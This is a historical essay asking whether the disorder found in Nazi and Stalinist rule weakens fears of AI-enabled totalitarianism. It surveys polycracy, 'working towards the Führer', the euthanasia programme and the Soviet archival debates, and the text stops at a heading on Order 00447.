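# Do the limits of Nazi and Stalinist control tell against AI-enabled totalitarianism?

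## What "total control" meant, and what the question is

Totalitarianism is a form of rule that aims to direct all of social life through one party, an official ideology and terror. Roberts, in *Totalitarianism* (2020), traces the word to an Italian anti-fascist who coined it in 1923 as a term of abuse. Mussolini's Fascists promptly adopted it to describe their own revolution, but Hitler's Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union became the standard examples. After the Second World War, people commonly pictured both as machines in which an order given at the top took effect at the bottom. But specialists who went through the evidence found that the regimes were, in Roberts's summary, chaotic, messy and ultimately out of control.

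Since the 2000s a different group of writers has argued that advanced technology, especially artificial intelligence, could give a ruler the control that Hitler and Stalin lacked. If the two standard examples of totalitarianism never had total control, is there less reason to fear that AI could bring it about? There might be, since people who fear this seem to rely on an account of the past that historians have discarded. But Hitler and Stalin may have fallen short because they had only tools like card indexes and informers, in which case their failure is poor evidence about a dictator with better ones. The answer depends largely on what "total control" means, and the theorists who made the idea famous did not all mean the same thing by it.

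### The theory of the 1950s

In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), the political theorist Hannah Arendt argued that the Nazi and Stalinist regimes aimed to dominate every individual in every part of life, and eventually everyone on earth. Obedience was not enough, because an obedient person still decides to obey and might stop. The aim was to eliminate what she called spontaneity, until people merely reacted. She thought the regimes had come near this only in the concentration camps, which she described as laboratories. Outside the camps, she thought, it could not work, because spontaneity is part of being alive and because facts from a freer world abroad would keep leaking in. She also admitted that nobody knew how far life under these regimes had changed people's characters.

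Arendt wrote that totalitarian states certainly do not strike observers as monolithic. The Nazis kept the German Foreign Office and nearly all its staff, but added a party foreign-affairs bureau under Alfred Rosenberg, another under Joachim von Ribbentrop, and an SS office for dealings with "racially Germanic" groups in neighbouring countries. Historians later called this sort of rule by competing power centres polycracy. Arendt saw the disorder as a source of strength. If several offices have the same task, none of them can block the leader, because he can drop one and use another, and the dropped office may never learn that it has been replaced. She thought the system was wasteful, since conflicting orders delayed real work and constant dismissals destroyed experience, but that it gave the leader "unparalleled certainty that all commands will always be carried out".

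That phrase describes control as already achieved, and it is the part of her account most open to challenge. She inferred the leader's power largely from how he arranged his offices, but only local records can show whether a command took effect in a particular factory or village.

Arendt was more careful about what the police could know. The tsarist secret police, the Okhrana, reportedly kept a large card for each suspect, with his name at the centre, colour-coded circles around it for his political friends, other acquaintances and friends of friends, and lines connecting them. Only the size of the card limited the method. Arendt imagined one map of the whole population that would show an official at a glance who was close to whom, and she thought making it would be difficult but not impossible. She put reading minds in a different class, because nobody can know another person's heart beyond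 doubt. She wrote that torture is a futile attempt to do so.

The other classic account is more of a checklist. Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski, both political scientists, published *Totalitarian Dictatorship and Autocracy* in 1956, three years after a conference designed, according to Turner (2023), in *Carl Friedrich's Path to "Totalitarianism"*, to produce a consensus on the subject. They defined totalitarian dictatorship by six connected traits, which the web page *The Totalitarian Syndrome* reproduces from the edition of 1965. In slightly plainer words these are:

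1. an elaborate ideology, total in scope and promising a perfect final age;
2. a single mass party, typically under one man;
3. a system of physical or psychological terror, which the party or the secret police runs;
4. near-complete control, by means of modern technology, of mass communication;
5. a similar control of weapons;
6. central direction of the economy.

None of the traits on the list requires the state to know what each person does or to make each person obey. The ideology states an aim. The party and the terror police are institutions, and a country can have both without their working well. The last three traits are achievements, but they consist of control over transmitters and printing presses, guns, and factories. A government can own every radio station in the country without knowing what families say about the broadcasts.

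Elsewhere in the book the two authors went further. They judged that the totalitarian leader had "more nearly absolute power than any previous type of political leader" and that the regime's propaganda was highly effective, as quoted in Brooker's *Non-Democratic Regimes*, a textbook that summarises both classic theories. But they also allowed for "islands of separateness", such as churches and universities, where a person could hold aloof, and they knew that the fascist economies had stayed largely in private hands. Bäcker and Rak (2021) object that the authors never said what counts as meeting a trait, which makes the achievements on the list, such as "near complete" control, hard to check. Friedrich changed the list within about ten years. Turner reports that he dropped terror from the definition when the communist regimes of the 1960s gave it up as a method.

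This theory bears directly on AI because it held from the start that new machines change what an autocrat can do. Four of the six traits had a technological side, and Friedrich and Brzezinski (1969), in *The General Characteristics of Totalitarian Dictatorship*, called totalitarianism, in a sense, the adaptation of autocracy to twentieth-century industrial society.

### Did anyone believe in total control?

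Defenders of the concept of totalitarianism complain that its critics attacked a version few theorists held. *The Great Terror on steroids* (2025), a counterfactual study of Stalin's purges, sorts the theories into three groups. In the first, which includes Arendt's, the regime makes a doomed attempt to force society into an ideological blueprint. In the second, it constantly mobilises people in pursuit of a bolder politics than liberalism. In the third, it seeks total control as an end in itself. The study calls this third version a sort of straw man, popularised by historians more or less hostile to the concept, including Sheila Fitzpatrick and Martin Broszat. Roberts makes the same complaint. The historian Richard Overy dismissed totalitarianism in 2004 as a "political-science fantasy" of unlimited power, and Roberts asks who ever said that it was all about total control. He argues that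 these states abolished privacy and free time mainly to put people to use.

A regime that aimed for total control but fell short can still count as totalitarian. In *Further Reflections on Totalitarian and Authoritarian Regimes*, Linz quotes the historian Emilio Gentile, who argues that the failure of totalitarianism in Fascist Italy does not prove it never existed, because the attempt shaped the lives of millions. Linz also quotes François Furet, who saw totalitarianism as a matter of degree and considered Nazi Germany less totalitarian in 1937 than in 1942.

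The complaint is about half right. Neither classic theory described a state that saw and directed everything, but the critics had some basis for their reading, since Arendt did write of commands that are always carried out. If, as the defence holds, totalitarianism is only an aspiration, then disorder under Hitler and Stalin cannot refute the concept, but the concept also gives no reason to think that anyone, with any tools, could achieve that aspiration.

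### Four things that control can mean

*Total control*, taken strictly, means that the state knows what everyone does and can make everyone do what it wants. A government with even one thriving black market falls short of this standard.

*Effective domination* asks for much less: no organised opposition can form and succeed, even if a large part of life escapes the state. Brooker cites William Sheridan Allen's study of a German town in which the local Nazis could make people attend meetings and pretend enthusiasm, though this was largely a charade that both sides had agreed on. The townspeople kept their opinions, and the Nazis kept the town. Arendt dated the end of organised resistance to about 1935 in Germany and about 1930 in the Soviet Union. (The officers who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944 did manage to form a conspiracy. It failed.)

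*The capacity for mass atrocity* is the ability to kill, deport or imprison people in huge numbers. A regime can have it even if it is disorganized and knows little about the people it targets. *The Great Terror on steroids* describes Stalin's Great Terror of 1936 to 1938 as a set of escalating campaigns that overlapped more or less chaotically. And as Arendt saw, the regimes chose many of their victims by category, as Jews, as kulaks (the better-off peasants), or as descendants of the old ruling classes. The police could arrest these people without finding out what they had done, let alone what they thought.

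*Durability* is how long a regime lasts. Hitler's lasted twelve years and ended in military defeat, while the Soviet state outlived Stalin by thirty-eight years, with far less terror. Behrends (2017), in *Dictatorship*, finds that dictatorships generally lose power only when they lose a war or when the dictator loses the support of elites, especially the army and the secret police. He treats the communist rulers' surrender of power between 1989 and 1991 as an anomaly, because they could have put the protests down. Linz likewise attributes the Soviet collapse to decisions by leaders who had lost their faith in the ideology and their will to use violence. If that is right, a regime's durability may depend less on how closely it watches the population than on the people who carry out the surveillance.

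Total control would entail effective domination, but the reverse does not hold. An argument that AI would make a regime last longer therefore does not by itself show that AI would let the regime see and direct everything, and evidence against the second claim may not count against the first.

### Rulers and their subordinates

Economists and political scientists call the most general obstacle to a ruler's total control the principal–agent problem. A principal (here, the ruler) has difficulty getting an agent (a subordinate) to do what the principal wants when the agent knows more and wants other things.

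Suppose a ruler orders a regional chief to collect 100 tonnes of grain from each district, and the chief passes the order to a local official. The official knows that his district could supply the 100 tonnes, but also that if it does, next year's target will be 110, and that he must live among the people who go short. So he reports a bad harvest and sends 80. The regional chief half suspects the truth, but he has already told the ruler that his region is thriving, he needs the official's loyalty, and an inquiry might expose his own dealings. He records 90 and blames the railway for the missing ten. The ruler now has false beliefs about the harvest and both men.

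Small failures of this kind compound. If each level of an administration faithfully carries out nine in ten of the orders it receives, and the failures are independent, 81 per cent of the ruler's orders get through two levels and only 59 per cent get through five. The obvious remedies are harsher punishment and inspection, but harsher punishment gives local officials a stronger reason to hide any failure to obey as well as a stronger reason to obey. Inspectors are agents too, and may take bribes or act to protect their careers.

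Stalin faced the problem in 1935, when Nikolai Yezhov, who was running a purge of the Communist Party's membership, complained that local party leaders were sheltering "their people" from scrutiny. *The Great Terror on steroids* reports that Stalin let Yezhov scrap the purge and begin a stricter one, in which delegates from a central party department worked alongside the regional leaders and anyone could come forward at the hearings. Stalin could then check the regional leaders against the delegates, and both against the people below them. The rival police services that Arendt described inside every Soviet factory served a similar purpose. Each reported separately to Moscow, and none knew whose report Moscow would act on. Arendt saw this arrangement as a sign of the leader's power, but it can as easily be read as a sign of how little he could trust any single report.

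### How the history could bear on AI

If the historians are right about the disorder, their findings could bear on claims about AI in three ways, depending on the claim.

The limits historians have found in Stalin's control could refute a premise of one argument about AI. Someone might argue that Stalin came close to total control with paper files and informers, so a ruler with AI would need only a little more to achieve it. If Stalin was never close, that argument fails. But someone else might argue that Stalin wanted total control and lacked the means, and that AI would supply them. That argument starts from those limits, so the historians' findings don't weaken it.

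The Nazi and Stalinist cases could help us identify limits that would persist under AI. Whether a limit would persist depends more on its cause than on its size. The Okhrana, the tsarist secret police, ran out of room on its filing cards, which would not happen with a computer. But if a ruler was badly informed because frightened subordinates told him what he wanted to hear, more storage would not help, and better surveillance would help only if it bypassed them. So for each limit, we need to ask whether it came from missing technology or from the need to rule through other people.

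The limits of Nazi and Stalinist control could instead show that catastrophe never required total control. If so, even a convincing proof that AI cannot deliver total control would not rule out a repetition of the worst that Hitler and Stalin did.

A single episode can count in more than one of these ways. If Yezhov was right, provincial party leaders in 1935 were able to protect their people, and anyone who thinks Stalin's word was enough has to explain how. Whether their counterparts could do the same under a ruler with AI depends on whether he would still need provincial party leaders. The protection also did not last, since the Great Terror began the following summer.

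## Rival agencies in the Nazi state: the debate from the 1940s to the 1990s

Ernst Fraenkel and Franz Neumann, two German lawyers who had once shared a practice, described the divisions of the Nazi state while it was at the height of its power. Both published their books in exile.

Fraenkel's *The Dual State* (1941) describes two kinds of government in Nazi Germany. In what he called the normative state, courts and officials went on applying the law, so a firm could still sue a customer over an unpaid bill. In the prerogative state, the party and the police took whatever measures they thought politically necessary, and no court could stop them. The border between the two was not fixed. As Burrin summarises it in *Charisma and Radicalism in the Nazi Regime*, the normative state existed only because the prerogative state tolerated it, and the prerogative state kept encroaching on it.

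Neumann's *Behemoth* (1942) took its title from the biblical monster that Thomas Hobbes had used to represent chaos. Neumann doubted that Germany still had a state. He saw four groups (the party, the army, the civil service and heavy industry), each of which made its own rules, ran its own administration and judged its own people. Their leaders struck informal bargains, and each group then carried out its part. Hitler's authority made these bargains binding on everyone else. In a 1944 supplement, Neumann dropped the civil service from the four groups because he thought it no longer acted independently.

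Burrin objects that Neumann denied that the state was unified but treated each of the four groups as if it were, when none was. Industrialists had conflicting interests. Conscription brought the army younger officers who were devoted to the regime, and the party's weak headquarters in Munich constantly lost control of its sections. Neumann also left out the churches. His picture of powerful allies making deals fits 1933 much better than 1943.

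### How the rivalries arose

In the 1960s and 1970s a group of West German historians took up Neumann's idea and tried to explain Nazi policy mainly by the regime's competing institutions. They became known as structuralists, or functionalists, and the leading figures were Martin Broszat, Hans Mommsen and Peter Hüttenberger. They called what they found polycracy, a term older than the regime. *Polycracy As An A-System Of Rule* traces it to Johannes Popitz, a finance official of the 1920s who complained that private interests and party politics were breaking up the authority of the Weimar Republic. Hüttenberger defined the term in a 1976 essay. The Spanish translation, *Policracia nacionalsocialista* (1992), describes several largely autonomous holders of power that may come into conflict, with no constitution that all of them accept. What each can do depends on its strength relative to the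 others at the time.

The rivalry began with the way Hitler came to office. He needed the civil service, the army and the employers, so he left them largely in place. Hüttenberger points out that the Nazi party specialised in election propaganda and street terror, and that after March 1933 it had no more elections to win. It owned no factories, the army wanted no competitor, and its members expected jobs. So its branches moved into whatever areas the others had left open, where they clashed with officials and with one another. The rivals' tasks could therefore overlap without anyone planning it. In Bavaria, between the summer of 1933 and the spring of 1934, the party's storm troopers, the interior minister, a regional party chief, Heinrich Himmler's SS and the conservatives around the governor competed for power in shifting alliances.

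Hitler then added new agencies. When he wanted something done fast, he named a plenipotentiary, a special commissioner who answered to him alone. In July 1933 he put Fritz Todt in charge of the motorways, and in autumn 1936 he put Hermann Göring in charge of the Four-Year Plan to prepare the economy for war. In *Polykratie*, a survey of the theory, Hachtmann (2018) notes that absolutist princes and the Weimar governments had also used commissioners, but Weimar's had fairly precise tasks and usually a time limit. The Nazi commissioners' powers tended to grow, and the regime seldom closed the offices whose work they had taken over, so almost every appointment created a quarrel.

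The pattern recurred at lower levels. The German Labour Front, which had replaced the trade unions, had ten central offices in June 1933 and more than sixty by 1941, with blurred boundaries between them. Germans joked that the cogwheel in its emblem was really a saw that the Front's officials used to saw one another off.

In most governments ministers settle such disputes in cabinet, but Hitler hated chairing his, and drafts increasingly circulated on paper instead. Ian Kershaw recounts in *'Working Towards the Führer.' Reflections on the Nature of the Hitler Dictatorship* (1993) that the ministers had stopped meeting for good by early 1938. Burrin reports that during the war Hitler forbade them to meet even for a beer.

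Once the cabinet had gone, power depended on access to Hitler. About a hundred people answered to him individually. Anyone who saw him might come away with a decision, or at least with a remark to quote against a rival. Hans Lammers, who headed the Reich Chancellery and was the ministers' only link to Hitler, wrote to an adjutant in October 1938 to beg for an appointment, because urgent business had been piling up for nearly seven weeks. Even when Hitler made a decision, the people it affected might not know about it. The government left unpublished 494 of the 650 orders, decrees and written directives by Hitler on record for 1939 to 1945. One of the unpublished decrees gave Himmler the power to seize land in the annexed territories, and the judges before whom people contested the seizures had never heard of it.

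Hitler mostly let his subordinates fight. One of his adjutants recalled after the war that Hitler disliked reading documents and believed many things sorted themselves out if left alone. Kershaw thinks Hitler had reasons besides indolence. He saw life as a struggle and was inclined to wait for the winner, and backing a loser could have damaged his reputation for never being wrong.

Mommsen concluded that Hitler was in some respects a "weak dictator" who put off decisions, guarded his prestige and gave way to whoever was around him. Hüttenberger suggested that Hitler often acted as a kind of notary, certifying what others had already drafted. Broszat applied the argument to ideology. He argued that the regime promised a united and racially pure people's community, but building one would have upset interests on which the regime depended. Persecuting enemies upset no such interests, so that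 was the part of the programme it carried out.

### Was the disorder Hitler's method?

The intentionalists, who explain Nazi policy mainly by Hitler's aims, did not deny the confusion. Karl Dietrich Bracher had described it as early as 1956 and argued that the dictator owed his key position to it, because power groups that obstruct one another each need the man who can decide between them. Klaus Hildebrand presented the dispute as a choice between rule by one and rule by many in the title of his essay *Monokratie oder Polykratie* (1981). *Polycracy As An A-System Of Rule* quotes the historian Walther Hofer, who wrote that the rivalries were "directed not against Hitler but for him", since each contender hoped to impress him by carrying out his plans most promptly.

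Both sides can cite the origin of the Four-Year Plan as evidence. By 1936 Germany was short of foreign currency and raw materials. Hjalmar Schacht, the economics minister, controlled foreign trade and so could slow rearmament. Hitler wrote a memorandum demanding that Germany make itself independent of imports, and gave copies to Göring and the war minister but not to Schacht. According to Hüttenberger, Hitler may also have benefited from a split in industry, where chemical and electrical firms stood to gain from the new policy at the expense of coal and steel. Hitler put Göring in charge of the plan, and Schacht left the ministry the following year.

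A structuralist can't easily argue that Hitler was acting here as a notary, merely certifying what others had decided. Hüttenberger himself, arguing against an East German historian, observed that if rival industrial groups needed Hitler in order to beat each other, he must have held a strong position. Yet Kershaw notes that Hitler composed no other major policy document himself between 1933 and 1945, and that he wrote this one in frustration and fury. Hitler also had to keep his economic policy from his economics minister, which suggests that he didn't have firm control of his government.

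Burrin sides with the intentionalists on Hitler's ability to decide. There is plentiful evidence that Hitler intervened steadily and in detail in foreign policy, military affairs and the war economy. In civil matters, his apparent indecision was sometimes a veto. When ministers had agreed on a directive he disliked, he had the officials rework it until it suited him. His policy towards the Jews advanced unevenly in the early years, but it never went backwards.

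The disorder strengthened Hitler, but there is much less evidence that he created it through a deliberate policy of divide and rule. Kershaw finds no systematic policy of divide and rule, and Hüttenberger thinks much of the disorder arose as the agencies encroached on one another and made compromises. Hachtmann holds that the regime deliberately built competition into its administration, but that it appointed the commissioners ad hoc, without a master plan.

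The claim that Hitler got his way on what mattered to him is circular if we infer what mattered to him from what he achieved. It is better tested against aims he had stated beforehand. He had preached conquest and the removal of the Jews since the 1920s, and divided government did not prevent him from pursuing either. But he also wanted a more thoroughly Nazi society than he got, and he had to put up with the churches until the end. In 1941 he remarked that he had "totally lost sight" of the party's organisations, and he seemed rather pleased at how they had developed. The intentionalist reply is therefore evidence that Hitler was not a figurehead, but it does not show that he had total control.

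### "Working towards the Führer"

In a 1993 article, Kershaw asked how policy could keep growing more radical when Hitler so seldom gave directions. He found his answer in a routine speech of February 1934 by Werner Willikens, a state secretary in the food ministry. Willikens said that Hitler could hardly order everything he intended from above, so it was everyone's duty "to try to work towards the Führer along the lines he would wish". Those who made mistakes would notice soon enough, he said, and those who guessed well would one day see their work suddenly become law.

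In rough outline, Hitler named a distant aim, such as a Germany without Jews, and left the method open. Officials with overlapping tasks proposed or simply carried out measures they expected him to like. If a measure succeeded, he approved it afterwards, and the official's agency gained powers, money or staff. Rivals saw this and offered something harsher. Mommsen told Gordon, Morris Reich and Goldberg in *An Interview With Prof. Hans Mommsen* (1997) that Hitler always prevented legal action against radical racists, even those who had committed crimes. Officials therefore risked little by going too far and could lose influence to rivals if they held back.

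Kershaw explained Hitler's place in this with the sociologist Max Weber's idea of charismatic authority, in which followers obey a person because they believe he has extraordinary gifts and a mission. Such authority erodes rules and procedures that might otherwise have restrained the regime. Kershaw could also use the idea to answer both schools. Hitler was indispensable, because without him the rivals would have had no common direction and nobody who could license what they did, but he did not have to plan or order the steps.

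The phrase has weaknesses. In the same speech Willikens complained that many people waited for instructions, and he expected them to go on doing so. He was exhorting people, so we can't infer from his words how common the behaviour was. Kershaw also stretches the idea to people with no interest in Hitler's aims, such as a businessman who ruined a competitor by casting doubt on his "Aryan" descent. Such people helped the regime, but saying that they were working towards the Führer doesn't explain why they acted. Burrin objects that Kershaw lists the functions Hitler performed, as unifier, activator and enabler, but never uses the word "decision".

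Particular cases provide better evidence. In May 1942 Arthur Greiser, who governed the Warthegau, a part of Poland that Germany had annexed, proposed killing 35,000 Poles with incurable tuberculosis. Others objected that the secret would get out, and thought Hitler would have to be consulted. Greiser replied that he saw no need to ask Hitler again, because Hitler had already told him to use his own judgement in dealing with the Jews. By then Greiser had recommended killing 100,000 Jews.

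### A petition to Hitler's private chancellery

The killing of disabled children began with a letter to the Chancellery of the Führer in late 1938 or 1939, in which the father of a severely disabled baby asked for permission to have the child killed. This office, under Philipp Bouhler, dealt with private letters to Hitler. It was separate from Lammers's Reich Chancellery and from the party's own chancellery, and it had little important business.

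Bouhler's staff put the petition before Hitler, who sent one of his doctors, Karl Brandt, to examine the baby. Brandt told the doctors in charge that they could go ahead, and the child died. Hitler then authorised Brandt and Bouhler, by word of mouth, to deal with similar cases in the same way.

The officials had to work out nearly everything else. With help from the interior ministry's health department, they set up a committee with a scientific-sounding name as a front. In August 1939 the ministry instructed doctors and midwives to report infants with certain conditions. Three medical assessors then used the completed forms to decide which children to kill, without seeing them. By the usual estimate, doctors and nurses killed at least 5,000 children under this scheme.

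To extend the killing to adults, Hitler first turned to Leonardo Conti, the government's senior health official. Bouhler, who did not want to lose the task to a rival, secured it for himself and Brandt. Those taking part wanted written authorisation. Kershaw stresses that Hitler expressly ruled out a law or a decree and gave the authorisation in a few lines typed on his private headed paper. On that basis, the programme had killed more than 70,000 people in Germany by mid-1941. Burrin adds that some of the deaths led to court cases, and the justice ministry had to tell the judges that a secret order existed.

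Hitler gave permission twice, but he never gave an order in the ordinary sense, setting out who was to die, how, and under whose direction. He didn't need to. Many doctors and eugenicists had long wanted to rid the country of people they considered hereditarily inferior, and the sterilisation law of July 1933 had shown them that the new government would drop the old restraints. Bouhler's staff needed an area of work of their own, and the interior ministry supplied the means of finding the victims. Intentionalists are right that the programme did not begin until Hitler approved it, but Bouhler's office gave it its shape.

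The beginning of this story is somewhat uncertain because it rests largely on what Brandt and members of Bouhler's staff said after the war. They had reason to emphasize a father's plea and Hitler's decision and to play down their own initiative. Historians still disagree about the date of the petition and the identity of the child.

### Why rivalry hampered planning and hastened persecution

Rivalry did a good deal of damage to German administration. In the mid-1930s one ministry directed the economy. By the middle of the war, Burrin writes, there were three centres of power: Albert Speer's armaments ministry, Fritz Sauckel's organisation for procuring foreign labour, and Himmler's police, who were building an economic empire on the work of concentration camp prisoners. In *Cumulative radicalisation and progressive self-destruction as structural determinants of the Nazi dictatorship*, an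 essay from the 1990s, Mommsen (2012) accepted that new agencies made the regime more efficient in the short term, but argued that in the longer run they dissolved the government's unity and authority.

Rivalry obstructed coordinated plans because they required agencies to give things up. If Speer was to have more workers, someone else had to have fewer and would resist. Persecution seldom required such sacrifices, so the same rivalry did not slow it down. An agency could add a new measure against the Jews without taking anything from a powerful competitor, because no agency defended the Jews. Mommsen emphasized this in his interview with Gordon and colleagues. The party's radicals, shut out of most fields of policy, turned to the one field that vested interests did not block, and officials were glad to steer them there.

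He called the way this competition drove policy to ever greater extremes "cumulative radicalisation". One of his examples was the pogrom of November 1938. The party's local branches were short of money and wanted Jewish property. Göring wanted foreign currency to buy raw materials. Himmler and his deputy Reinhard Heydrich wanted the Jews to emigrate. That autumn the Gestapo tried to push 16,000 Polish Jews over the border, but Polish officials obstructed the operation, and the regime lost face. Then Herschel Grynszpan shot a German diplomat in Paris. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, instigated the pogrom, and Kershaw is clear that he did so with Hitler's express approval.

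The agencies never fully settled their conflict, but they agreed to exclude the Jews completely from the German economy. The party did not get the money it had hoped for, and Heydrich received the task of coordinating policy towards the Jews. The agencies' compromise left the victims worse off than several of the original proposals would have.

Failed plans could have the same effect. Mommsen estimated that Adolf Eichmann and Odilo Globocnik, two of the chief organisers of the genocide, at first spent about 80 per cent of their time on resettling ethnic Germans in the east and only a tenth on what the Nazis called the Jewish question. The resettlement failed almost completely. In his view, mass murder was the only part of a much larger scheme for reordering eastern Europe that the regime ended up carrying out.

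This explains the pace of the persecution better than its target. Burrin objects that Broszat and Mommsen made too little of Hitler's antisemitism. He argues that the disappearance of the Jews was a concrete aim from the start, though the method remained open. Rivalry alone cannot account for the choice of victim, since rivalry between agencies in other countries does not generally lead to genocide. The genocide also required a leader who had named the Jews as the enemy and who rewarded those who attacked them.

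Some historians now think the structuralists also exaggerated the chaos. Hachtmann quotes Wolfgang Seibel on the irony of calling the Nazi elite too amateurish to carry out its own crimes effectively, and points out that the regime fought much stronger opponents for nearly six years. Rival agencies within the regime had ways of cooperating. The regional party chiefs met regularly until 1944 to hear the leadership's plans, and businessmen, officers and politicians mixed in gentlemen's clubs. In January 1942, state secretaries from several ministries met in the Berlin district of Wannsee to organise the murder of Europe's Jews. Hachtmann suspects that the archives are misleading here, because quarrels produce letters while friendly understandings often leave no written record.

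Hachtmann also disputes the view that polycracy was destroying the regime. Kershaw and Mommsen both thought that the Nazi state, unlike Stalin's, could not settle down and outlive its leader. Hachtmann replies that the regime's networks kept it stable into the last years of the war, and that its drive for war ruined it. For Kershaw this is no real objection, because he saw war as central to Nazism. The defeat of 1945 makes it impossible to know how long such a state could have lasted in peacetime.

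The Nazi case is therefore strong evidence against total control but hardly any evidence against the capacity for mass atrocity. Much of the disorder came from the way Hitler held power. Better communications would have sped up Lammers's letters, but Schacht still would not have received the memorandum that Hitler had chosen to keep from him. A ruler with AI who held power in the same way could expect a good deal of the same disorder.

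### Structures and guilt

In the mid-1970s Hildebrand accused the theorists of polycracy of playing down the dictatorship and setting aside questions of guilt and responsibility. Explaining the crimes as the result of a process may make it seem that nobody in particular committed them.

This was partly right, though the main beneficiaries were senior civil servants rather than the leading Nazis. Hachtmann describes how the civil servants claimed after 1945 that all-powerful commissioners and party organisations had left them no choice. Neumann's view that the civil service had lost its independent influence, which many historians adopted, supported this claim for decades. More recent studies of the finance, economics and labour ministries have found that officials kept considerable freedom to act, and that the regime could not have managed without their expertise, above all in the persecution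 and murder of the Jews.

Mommsen defended the approach by arguing that it helps to prevent a repetition. In the 1997 interview he said that every ruler will find some more or less convincing ideology to justify violence. In his view, the rule of law is undermined mainly by structural conditions, and this makes terror and mass murder possible. He did not think the role of these conditions made the perpetrators innocent. He argued that fanatics like Goebbels could not have carried out the genocide without many people whose main motive was not ideological. He also held that antisemitism kept conservative generals and senior officials from protesting.

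That only partly answers Hildebrand, because explaining how institutions encourage crime does not establish how much blame each person in them bears. But the structural account does not excuse those people either. If Hitler's orders had settled everything, the assessors who marked the children's forms could have said that they were merely obeying. That defence becomes weaker as historians find more evidence that subordinates acted on their own initiative.

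By 1997 Mommsen thought that the two schools were merging. Historians who had once stressed ideology were using structural arguments, and he in turn accepted many of their arguments. But in *Changing Historical Perspectives on the Nazi Dictatorship*, Mommsen (2009) reported that critics were again attacking his approach for indirectly excusing Nazi crimes. He also wrote that a more moral interpretation, centred on the "people's community" and Hitler's charisma, was about to replace it.

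## How far Stalin controlled his own state: from the Smolensk files to the opened archives

Soon after the war, historians could read the captured papers of many Nazi ministries, but for the Soviet Union they had papers from only one province. In 1941 the German army carried off the Communist Party's files for Smolensk, in western Russia, and in 1945 the American army took them from the Germans. The Spectator's *Dead Souls* (1959) put the collection at 200,000 pages. The files stop in 1938 and are mostly the party's own records, so they show the secret police only from outside.

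Merle Fainsod, an American political scientist, used the Smolensk files for *Smolensk under Soviet Rule* (1958) and was the first to notice how often Moscow and the province were in conflict. Local committees frequently proposed their own leaders and left Moscow to confirm them. He was surprised that ordinary members fiercely abused their party secretaries at some meetings. Fainsod still held that the regime was totalitarian, and he treated the disorder as inefficiency in a system that kept the province under firm control. His view comes close to describing effective domination without total control.

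### What the revisionists claimed

From the 1970s a younger generation of historians, the revisionists, rejected the totalitarian model. They made several different claims about Moscow's control, though their critics often attribute to them the single thesis that Stalin was weak.

J. Arch Getty re-examined Fainsod's files in *Party and Purge in Smolensk* (1983). He described a party whose officials scrawled important records on torn bits of paper and took minutes, when they took them at all, on slips that looked like paper bags. In 1935 many party secretaries in the city did not know who their own party workers were. Getty also distinguished two events that earlier writers had treated as one. The party purges of 1933 to 1936 were membership reviews, in which local secretaries expelled people for drunkenness and old convictions as well as for opposition. In the police terror of 1937 and 1938,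 those same secretaries were often the victims. *Origins of the Great Purges* (1985) presented the terror as the bloody, improvised result of Moscow's piecemeal attempts to centralise power.

Getty thought the trouble was that Moscow had too little control over its provincial officials. He did not deny that the police could crush dissent, but he warned against mistaking an all-powerful police for a working bureaucracy. He suggested that the bureaucracy's weakness may have helped the police to grow.

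Sheila Fitzpatrick's studies from the late 1970s were about Soviet society. In her account, young communists hounded non-party professors and engineers between 1928 and 1931, often going further than the leadership had asked, and workers whom the regime promoted into better jobs became its supporters. On this view, which is compatible with a strong dictator, Moscow made the policies but their results depended on people with their own aims.

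Moshe Lewin argued in *The Making of the Soviet System* (1985) that collectivisation, which forced the peasants into collective farms from 1929, uprooted so many people that the country became a "quicksand society". The regime built an ever larger bureaucracy to hold it together. Stalin could remove any official he liked, but he still needed officials, and the replacements soon behaved much like those he had removed.

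All three had very little evidence to work with. When Barber reviewed the books by Getty and Lewin in *Stalin's Purges*, scholars' estimates of the deaths still ranged from a few hundred thousand to fifteen million. Getty distrusted the memoirs of survivors and defectors, few of whom had been close to the leadership. But a provincial party archive has its own bias, because it is full of Moscow's complaints about disobedience and has little about what Stalin and the head of his secret police said to each other.

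### What the archives changed

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, historians could read much of that correspondence. *Allocation under Dictatorship* (Gregory and Harrison 2005) surveys what they found. Unlike Hitler with the killing of disabled children, Stalin did not keep his name off difficult decisions or pass them on by word of mouth. Between 1930 and 1941 the government published almost 4,000 decrees and issued more than 28,000 secret ones. From about 1932 Stalin got his way whenever he insisted, and nobody in the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, opposed him on the general direction of policy.

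The archives also gave historians a more reliable count of the victims. Between October 1936 and November 1938 the police arrested about 1.7 million people, and courts and tribunals sentenced some 740,000 of them to death. Only about 100,000 of those arrested had any connection with the party, according to Meduza's *Questions you're too embarrassed to ask about Stalin's Great Terror* (2017). So the struggle between Moscow and its provincial secretaries, which fills the Smolensk files, could explain only a small part of the terror.

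Getty revised his account in essays published in 2013. He accepted that only Stalin could have ordered the mass killings, but argued that Stalin did so under pressure. According to Getty, Stalin had planned contested elections under the 1936 constitution, and the provincial secretaries, afraid of losing them, made him abandon the plan and authorise a massacre of their likely opponents. Getty's main evidence was a Politburo decision of 28 June 1937, which let Western Siberia set up a tribunal to condemn supposed rebels among the exiled kulaks. The decision looked like a concession to Robert Eikhe, the party chief there.

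The Russian historian Oleg Khlevniuk, in *Top Down vs. Bottom-up* (2015), traces the paperwork back a few weeks further. On 2 June a deputy of Nikolai Yezhov, by then head of the secret police (the NKVD), told the NKVD chief in Western Siberia, Sergei Mironov, to go after an underground network there, and added that Yezhov attached great importance to the matter. Mironov fabricated the evidence. Yezhov passed it to Stalin, and regional officials then asked for permission to act. If Khlevniuk is right, Moscow had in effect ordered the request it later granted.

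The secretaries were also in a weak position to dictate terms. Of the 58 who headed republics and major regions, 24 had lost their posts before July 1937, usually as a first step to arrest and execution. Eleven more lost theirs that month, and nearly all the rest by the end of the year. Khlevniuk adds that nobody has found evidence that Stalin ever meant to allow real competition in elections.

Other revisionists, including Wendy Goldman and William Chase, argued that ordinary people's accusations helped the terror to spread. Khlevniuk replies that the police worked mainly from their own card files and from confessions. Researchers in the Tomsk regional archive found denunciations in fewer than 0.5 per cent of the cases they examined.

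Khlevniuk takes a side in this dispute and calls his opponents something like a sect. But he supports his account of who started and stopped the killing with documents, while Getty relies on little more than an inference from the secretaries' interests. Khlevniuk concedes that the secretaries ran networks of loyal clients and that the terror did not work like a machine.

### Order 00447

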